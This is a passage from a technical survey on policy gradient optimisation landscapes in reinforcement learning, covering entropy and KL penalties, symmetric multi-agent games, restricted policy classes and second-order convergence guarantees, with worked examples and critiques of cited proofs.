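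The result is consistent with the 1/t rate, because the constant c in that rate can be extremely small. It is a worst case for plain gradient ascent with a fixed step size, and Li and colleagues suggest that adaptive step sizes might help. Natural policy gradient avoids the problem. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it comes within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states and actions. For γ = 0.97 and ε = 0.07, this is about 32,000 steps.

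### Penalties that bring the maximum back

Another remedy is to add a term to J that favours random policies. The most common choice is the entropy of the policy, −Σ_a π(a|s) ln π(a|s), multiplied by a coefficient τ, the temperature. Agarwal and colleagues instead subtract λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform policy u to π,

KL(u‖π) = Σ_a u(a) ln(u(a)/π(a)).

This divergence tends to infinity as the probability of any action tends to zero, whereas the entropy lies between 0 and the logarithm of the number of actions.

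The difference matters on a plateau. In the two-action example, the flow with the entropy term is

dx/dt = 2p(1 − p)(0.1 − τx),

which still has the small factor p(1 − p). With the KL penalty it is

dx/dt = 0.2p(1 − p) + λ(1 − 2p),

and the last term stays near λ as p tends to zero. With τ = λ = 0.02, the results are:

| Method | Time from p = 0.001 to 1/2 | Time from p = 10⁻⁶ to 1/2 | Final p | Curvature at the maximum |
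|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 5,064 | 5,000,000 | 1 | no maximum |
| Natural gradient flow | 69 | 138 | 1 | no maximum |
| Gradient flow with entropy | 2,360 | 1,400,000 | 0.993 | −0.00027 |
| Gradient flow with KL penalty | 255 | 600 | 0.910 | −0.017 |

The curvature is measured along the zero-sum space. The entropy term and the KL penalty both create a nondegenerate maximum there, but only the KL penalty makes the escape time logarithmic. The KL penalty also has a larger bias, since J at its maximum is 0.009 below the optimum, compared with 0.0007 for the entropy term. Raising τ to about 0.043 gives the entropy term the same bias as the KL penalty, but the escape from p = 0.001 still takes about 1,470 units of time.

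For problems with many states, Mei and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient with an entropy term converges geometrically to the optimum of the regularised objective. The entropy term lowers the Łojasiewicz exponent from 1 to 1/2, its value at a nondegenerate maximum. The constants again depend on how small the action probabilities become. Cen and Chi state that the optimal regularised policy loses at most τ ln|A|/(1 − γ) of return, where |A| is the number of actions.

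Agarwal and colleagues obtain a polynomial bound on the number of steps for the KL penalty, proportional to |S|²|A|²D²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²). They show that wherever the gradient of the penalised objective is small enough, the return is within 2λD/(1 − γ) of the optimum. The penalty pushes up the logits of unlikely actions, so an action with a positive advantage and a tiny probability would have a large gradient component. Where the gradient is small, every action with a positive advantage therefore has a probability of at least 1/(2|A|), and its advantage must be small.

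### Almost every reference policy

Comte and colleagues penalise the divergence from a general reference policy q instead of the uniform one. They state that for almost every q, the penalised objective is a Morse function and its maxima lie in a bounded region. The idea is the same as for linear tilts. For a single state,

−b KL(q‖π) = b Σ_a q(a)θ(a) − b ln Σ_a exp(θ(a)) + a constant,

where b is the weight of the penalty. Apart from the constant, changing q only tilts the function, so almost every q should make it Morse.

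The proof has a gap because it does not account for the fact that adding a constant to all the logits of a state changes neither J nor the penalty. Comte and colleagues treat the reference probabilities as free coefficients whose linear terms cover all directions in the space of logits. But the probabilities in each state sum to one, so they form a set of measure zero among all the coefficients. A statement about almost all coefficients therefore need not apply to them. For tabular softmax, the conclusion is also false as stated, because this invariance makes every critical point degenerate and the set of maxima unbounded.

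Restricting the logits to the zero-sum space fixes the argument. The reference policies then supply an open set of linear terms, so for almost every q the penalised objective is a Morse function. As the logits grow in any direction, some probability must tend to zero, so the objective tends to −∞ if J is bounded above. It then has a maximum, and all its maxima are nondegenerate and lie in a bounded region. In the full space of logits, each maximum becomes a flat surface with one dimension per state. The objective is therefore Morse–Bott near its maxima, which is the only condition the convergence theorem of Comte and colleagues places on its shape.

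### Local convergence and the chance of escape

That theorem extends the local result of Fehrman and colleagues to reinforcement learning, where the data come from one continuing run of the environment and the gradient estimates are biased. In round m the method estimates the gradient from about ℓm^(σ/2+κ) observations and takes a step of size α/(m + 1)^σ, with 2/3 < σ < 1. The theorem assumes that the environment settles quickly into its long-run behaviour under every policy near the maximum, but policies elsewhere may be unstable.

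If the run starts close enough to a maximum, the probability that J is still more than ε below its maximal value after m rounds is at most a constant times

L/(ε²m^(σ+κ)) + m^(1−σ−κ)/ℓ + αm^(−κ/2) + αm^(1−(σ+κ)/2)/√ℓ + α²/ℓ,

where L measures the effective size of the state space. If σ + κ > 2, every term except the last tends to zero as m grows. The term α²/ℓ bounds the chance that noise carries the run out of the neighbourhood at some point. Halving the initial step size divides it by four, and doubling the batches halves it, but more rounds do not reduce it.

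Comte and colleagues prove that this term is almost unavoidable under their assumptions. For any β > 0, they construct an objective for which the probability of failure is at least a constant times α^(2+β)/ℓ after any number of rounds. This objective has a single peak, equal to 1 − θ² near θ = 0, surrounded by a flat region where both the gradient and the noise are zero. The noise near the peak has finite variance but heavy tails, so a single step can move the iterate into the flat region, where it stays. The probability of failure may be smaller for problems with bounded noise.

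The theorem applies to the penalised objective, so its guarantee for J also depends on the bias the penalty introduces. Comte and colleagues bound the loss in J by b times the divergence from q to the optimal policy. Deterministic optima are the reason for adding the penalty, but when the optimal policy is deterministic, this divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

Their inequality gives a finite bound if the comparison policy is only nearly deterministic. In the two-action example with b = 0.02 and a uniform q, the policy with p = 0.9 loses 0.01 in reward and has a penalty of 0.0102, so the maximum of the penalised objective loses at most about 0.02 in J. The true loss is 0.009. The bound 2λD/(1 − γ) from Agarwal and colleagues is also finite for a uniform reference policy and equals 0.04 here.

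### Matching the penalty to the parameterisation

A nondegenerate maximum can still be so flat that gradient ascent is impractically slow. With an entropy term of weight τ, the optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the regularised return after taking the action. For two actions with rewards 1 and 0 and τ = 0.02, the worse action has probability e^(−50) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²² at the maximum, and the curvature there is about −8 × 10⁻²⁴.

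Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, change the parameterisation and the penalty together. They choose a convex function f, which defines a divergence D_f between policies, and let the logits θ stand for the policy ν that maximises

Σ_a ν(a)θ(a) − D_f(ν‖q)

in each state, where q is a fixed reference policy. They then subtract λD_f(π‖q) from the reward at every step. When D_f is the KL divergence with q as its second argument and q is uniform, this gives the ordinary softmax with an entropy term. For the Tsallis family with parameter 0 < α < 1, the probabilities fall like a power of the logits instead of exponentially.

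For each matched pair, the optimal logits are the regularised returns divided by λ, plus an arbitrary constant for each state. The logits can therefore still be shifted, so the maxima form a flat surface. Labbi and colleagues prove a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality whose constant depends on the smallest action probability, among other factors. This constant is positive at every θ, so every critical point is a global maximum. It can be exponentially small in the problem parameters with softmax and entropy, but is only polynomially small with the Tsallis pair.

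In the example with rewards 1 and 0, the Tsallis pair with α = 1/2, a uniform q and λ = 0.02 gives the worse action a probability of about 0.0008. The curvature at the maximum is about −10⁻⁶, which is small but 17 orders of magnitude larger than with softmax.

When the logits are far apart, the Tsallis objective is steeper than the softmax one because its probabilities are not as small. But it is flatter when both have the same small probability. Starting from p = 0.001 with rewards 1 and 0.9, the better action at first gains probability about a hundred times more slowly than under softmax with entropy. The advantage of the matched pair is that ordinary logits do not produce such small probabilities.

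Labbi and colleagues use these inequalities to derive bounds for the final iterate of stochastic policy gradient in tabular problems when every state has a positive starting probability. The method also projects the logits back onto a region where the inequality holds with a fixed constant. For the original objective without the penalty, their bound on the number of samples is polynomial in the problem parameters with the Tsallis pair but exponential for softmax with entropy. They note that no polynomial guarantee is known for softmax with entropy unless the method rescales the gradient, as the natural gradient does.

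## Restricted and shared policies

The tabular softmax policy has a separate logit for every state and action. Most practical policies have far fewer parameters and share them between states, actions or agents. Sharing confines gradient ascent to a subset of the possible policies, and it stops wherever the gradient has no component along that subset. A saddle of the full problem can become a maximum of the restricted one. A restriction can also trap gradient ascent at a policy that still has an ascent direction in the full problem.

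### Two identical taxis

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, give an example with two self-driving taxis. One group of people needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The taxis earn a joint payoff of 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they both serve the same group. If they choose the work trip with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is

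J(p, q) = 1 + p + q − 2pq.

The gradient (1 − 2q, 1 − 2p) vanishes only at (½, ½), where J = 1.5. The Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −2 off it, so the curvature is +2 along (1, −1) and −2 along (1, 1), which makes the point a nondegenerate strict saddle. The maximum value, 2, occurs at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under gradient flow, p − q grows like e^(2t), so a trajectory starting at (0.5005, 0.4995) reaches a corner after about 3.5 units of time.

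Suppose both taxis run the same policy, so that p = q. The objective becomes 1 + 2p − 2p². Its second derivative is −4, so it has a nondegenerate maximum at p = ½, where its value is 1.5. The line p = q is the stable set of the saddle. A shared policy always stays on this line, whereas separate random starting values of p and q miss it with probability one.

Sharing creates no new critical point here. On the line p = q, the two partial derivatives of J are equal by symmetry, and the derivative of the shared objective is their sum, so it is zero only where both partial derivatives are zero. Sharing does change the type of the critical point, because it removes the direction (1, −1). In a variant of the game where each group is large enough to need both taxis, J = 1 − p − q + 2pq. The point (½, ½) is again a saddle with separate parameters, but it is a minimum with a shared parameter.

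### Local optima are Nash equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Emmons and colleagues prove that in any game where all players receive the same payoff, every local optimum among symmetric strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Strategies are symmetric if players who are interchangeable in the game use the same strategy.

Suppose that one of m interchangeable players could gain an amount g > 0 by switching to some action. If all m players shift a small probability ε to that action, then with probability about mε exactly one player's action changes, which gains g on average. The probability that two or more actions change is only of order ε², so for small enough ε the payoff rises, and the original strategy was not a local optimum. At a local optimum, then, no player can gain by deviating alone, whether the deviation is small or large,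 because J is linear in each player's own probabilities.

The converse is false. In the variant with large groups, (½, ½) is a Nash equilibrium, but it is a minimum among symmetric strategies.

The theorem implies that once a team training one shared policy reaches a local optimum, updating one agent alone cannot raise the payoff, and at least two agents have to change. In the taxi game, J equals 1.5 for every p when q = ½.

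The result is robust to small errors. If each player's payoff differs from the common one by at most ε, no player gains more than 2ε by deviating alone. But the proof requires that a player can move a little probability onto any single action, which Emmons and colleagues point out is impossible with Gaussian policies. The result also concerns optima in the space of strategies, and in practice it may be impossible to verify that a trained network is near one.

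### Joint deviations

A Nash equilibrium can still be a saddle, because several players may gain by changing their strategies together. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in games they call non-degenerate, a symmetric local optimum is deterministic if and only if it remains a local optimum when players may use different strategies.

In a deterministic example, ten robots each choose action a, b or c. They earn 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and 0 otherwise. If every robot chooses b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, the second outcome occurs only 39% of the time, so the best shared policy is to choose a. This policy is also stable, since any small deviation, by one robot or several together, lowers the expected payoff.

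Emmons and colleagues tested how often the best symmetric strategy is mixed by generating games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 for each combination. They ran two optimisation methods ten times each on every game and kept the best result. The best symmetric strategy was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games with uniformly random payoffs, depending on the size of the game. In coordination games, where the best outcomes require everyone to choose the same action, it was never mixed.

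In the smallest case, with two players and two actions, the optimum is mixed exactly when the payoff for choosing different actions is the largest of the three payoffs. For random payoffs this has probability 1/3, close to the 36% that Emmons and colleagues found. Both figures are for random payoffs, and they conclude only that instability may be common if real games lack the structure of coordination games.

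Instability can greatly lower the payoff when players respond independently. In the taxi game, if each taxi values the home trip very slightly more, its best response to a partner who tosses a coin is to go home. Both then go home, and the payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. In the random games with unstable optima, the worst tiny changes in payoffs, followed by simultaneous best responses, lowered the payoff by 56% to 90% on average.

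### A different meaning of "degenerate"

In this theorem, "degenerate" is a game-theoretic term and does not refer to the Hessian. A mixed equilibrium is degenerate if no player's choice among the actions they mix matters, whichever actions the others draw from their mixtures. A deterministic equilibrium is degenerate if at least two players are indifferent between their action and some alternative.

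A game can be non-degenerate in this sense and still have a Hessian of zero at its equilibrium. Suppose four players choose between two actions and earn 1 if an odd number choose the first, and −1 otherwise. Let xᵢ be the probability that player i chooses the first action minus the probability of the second. Then

J = −x₁x₂x₃x₄.

With a shared policy, J is −x⁴, which has a degenerate maximum at x = 0. With separate policies, the same point is a non-strict saddle because J rises only at fourth order, for instance when one xᵢ is negative and the other three are positive. The theorem of Emmons and colleagues correctly classifies the uniform policy as unstable, but theorems about strict saddles do not cover this saddle.

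### One decision for two states

Sharing parameters between states can create traps that the full problem does not have. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) studies an example with two states, left and right. Switching states costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 and staying on the right is free. The discount factor is 0.8, and the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6.

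The policy cannot distinguish the states. It chooses "right" with probability θ in both, a restriction called state aggregation. The next state then depends only on the action, and summing the discounted costs gives

J(θ) = −5.4 − 7.8θ + 12θ².

This parabola has its minimum at θ = 0.325. Gradient ascent from any start below that value ends at θ = 0, where the agent always goes left and J = −5.4. The policy at θ = 1 has J = −1.2 and is the best of all policies, restricted or not. Gradient ascent can therefore end at a suboptimal policy even though the class contains the optimum.

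The always-left policy would not be a local optimum if each state had its own probability of choosing "right". Choosing "right" once in the right-hand state is an improvement, and once the agent stays there, moving over from the left is an improvement too. With a single θ, the probability changes in both states at once. At θ = 0 the agent spends 92% of its discounted time on the left, where choosing "right" once is 1.8 worse than choosing "left", and this loss outweighs the gain on the right.

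DeWeese and Qu call the ordinary gradient myopic. Near θ = 0, a run in which the agent chooses "right" m times has a probability of order θ^m, so only runs with a single "right" affect the slope. From the left, one such move incurs the cost of switching over and then the cost of switching back. Three in a row would add only 0.07 to the cost, but they do not affect the slope at θ = 0.

Their remedy is to draw a deterministic policy, here "always left" or "always right", and follow it for k steps before drawing again. This changes J for intermediate values of θ but not at θ = 0 or θ = 1:

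| k | Slope of J at θ = 0 | Starts that end at "always left" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.8 | θ < 0.325 |
| 2 | −1.13 | θ < 0.106 |
| 3 | +1.05 | none |

At k = 3 the trap at θ = 0 and the minimum between the two endpoints both disappear, and J rises until θ = 1.

DeWeese and Qu also prove a general bound. If the method can use every probability distribution over the allowed deterministic policies, then at any critical point or boundary optimum, the expected return of a policy drawn from the distribution is at most

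8γ^k g_max/(1 − γ)

below that of the best allowed deterministic policy, where g_max bounds the cost of one step. The bound shrinks exponentially with k and does not contain the mismatch coefficient, so it holds even if the starting distribution misses important states. It is loose for small k. In the example it equals 80 · 0.8^k, which rules out the trap only from k = 14 onwards, although the trap has already gone at k = 3.

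The bound compares the method with deterministic policies. If the two taxis must act alike, the best deterministic policy earns 1, while tossing coins earns 1.5. The bound therefore does not ensure that the method does as well as ordinary gradient ascent on the shared policy.

The computation grows with both the number of deterministic policies and k. The method assigns a probability to each deterministic policy, and in one of DeWeese and Qu's examples, two agents with three positions each already have 576 joint policies. As k grows, scoring a policy comes closer to evaluating it in full. The direction towards the optimum becomes uphill only at k = 7 in the 576-policy example, and at k = 3 in a smaller two-agent example. All the demonstrations are of this size, and they leave larger experiments to future work.

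### Linear softmax policies

A linear softmax policy chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(a)), where φ(a) is a fixed vector of features. Several actions then depend on the same parameters, and softmax gradient ascent is no longer guaranteed to reach the best action from every starting point.

Let six actions have the corners of a regular hexagon as their features, with rewards 1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.8 and 0 in order around it, and let the policy have two parameters. Wherever the actions with rewards 1 and 0.9 are equally likely, the policy also puts weight on the action between them or on those on the far side, and J is at most 0.8. A gradient flow that starts with probability 0.9 on the 0.9 action has J of at least 0.81. Because J never falls along the flow, it can't reach a point where the two actions are equally likely, so the best action always stays less likely than the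 0.9 action.

Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, study policies learned from logged data, as in recommendation systems. They show that with a linear softmax policy, the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions, even with a single state and deterministic rewards. This worst-case result relies on a theorem that Chen and co-authors proved in 2019, and it does not establish how common such maxima are in real data. Aouali and Sakhi add that the softmax plateau can lengthen in proportion to the number of actions.

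They recommend replacing the objective with a weighted log-likelihood, the sum of g log π(a) over the logged actions, where the weight g depends on the reward. For linear softmax policies this function is concave, and with a quadratic penalty it has a single nondegenerate maximum. In experiments with 60,000 to a million actions, maximising the weighted log-likelihood produced policies that were competitive with those from direct maximisation, and often better.

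But the new objective has a different maximum, which can be a poor policy. In the hexagon example, with uniformly logged data and the reward as the weight, the maximum is an almost uniform policy with J ≈ 0.454, compared with 0.45 for the uniform policy. Aouali and Sakhi also suggest restricting the policy to fewer actions, which shortens plateaus but can exclude the best action.

### Second-order guarantees for policy gradients

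When J may have poor local maxima, a more modest goal is to reach any local maximum and avoid the saddles. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019) prove a result of this kind in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*. They estimate the gradient from runs of random length, which removes the bias from cutting off an infinite sum of rewards. They take steps of size α and, at regular intervals, one larger step of size β.

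The larger steps serve the same purpose as the added noise in the perturbed methods. The sampled gradient is an estimated return multiplied by ∇log π(a|s). If all rewards have the same sign and are bounded away from zero, the estimated return is also bounded away from zero. If the Fisher information matrix is also uniformly positive definite, the mean square of the sampled gradient exceeds a fixed positive constant in every direction, including the escape direction at a saddle. A larger step amplifies this noise. Adding a constant to every reward can give them all the same sign without changing the best policy.

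With high probability, the method returns an approximate second-order stationary point, with gradient norm at most ε, after on the order of ε^(−9) steps, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, and ignoring all constants, β is about 10⁻⁴, α is about 10⁻⁹, and the method needs 10¹⁸ steps. Each step also takes about 100 interactions with the environment on average if γ = 0.97.

The assumption about the Fisher matrix is stronger than it looks. Tabular softmax violates it because its logits are redundant, and would still violate it without that redundancy because the matrix tends to zero as the policy becomes deterministic.

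Zhang and colleagues tested the method by training a small network to balance a pendulum, with 30 runs per method. Periodic large steps gave higher returns than constant steps, and shifting the rewards to have mixed signs removed the advantage. This agrees with the theory, but they did not measure the curvature where the runs ended, so the experiment does not show that the constant-step runs stopped at saddles. The network they describe also violates the Fisher assumption, because its hidden layers use softmax activations, which do not change when all their inputs shift by the same amount.

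Yang, Zheng and Pan (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points*, drop the periodic large steps and analyse REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, with a fixed step size of order ε². They state a sample complexity of order ε^(−9/2), or about 10⁹ sampled runs for ε = 0.01. Their proof divides the parameter space into three regions. Where the gradient is large, one step raises J on average. Near a saddle, J rises within a limited number of steps. Near a maximum, the iterates stay close to it for a long time.

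The count appears to have a gap, because the final argument assumes a rise of order ε^(9/2) at every step, while the proposition about saddles guarantees that rise only once per escape, which can take up to about ε^(−3/2) steps. Without that assumption, the propositions support a bound of order ε^(−6), which is still better than ε^(−9).

Both papers need a further assumption to conclude that second-order stationary points are local maxima. Zhang and colleagues assume that every saddle is strict. Yang and colleagues make the quantitative assumption that Ge and colleagues used for noisy gradient ascent, which includes strong concavity near every maximum. That assumption rules out non-strict saddles, degenerate maxima, and tabular softmax without a penalty, which has no finite maximum.

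In the four-player game, the uniform policy has zero gradient and zero curvature, so it is a second-order stationary point with J = 0, although the best value is 1. The shared taxi policy with value 1.5 is also a second-order stationary point, because it is a true maximum of the restricted objective.

Yang and colleagues check their assumption on a single example with three states and two policy parameters. On the unit square,

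J = (1 − θ₁² + θ₂²)/√(2π),

and they identify the origin as a strict saddle. Elsewhere J is exp((|θ|² − 2)/2)/√(2π), which they describe as strongly concave. As printed, this function is convex and grows without bound, and beyond a distance of about 1.96 from the origin the action probability it represents exceeds 1. The origin is also a corner of the square, where J jumps from 0.40 to 0.15 as θ₁ becomes negative, so J has no Hessian there.
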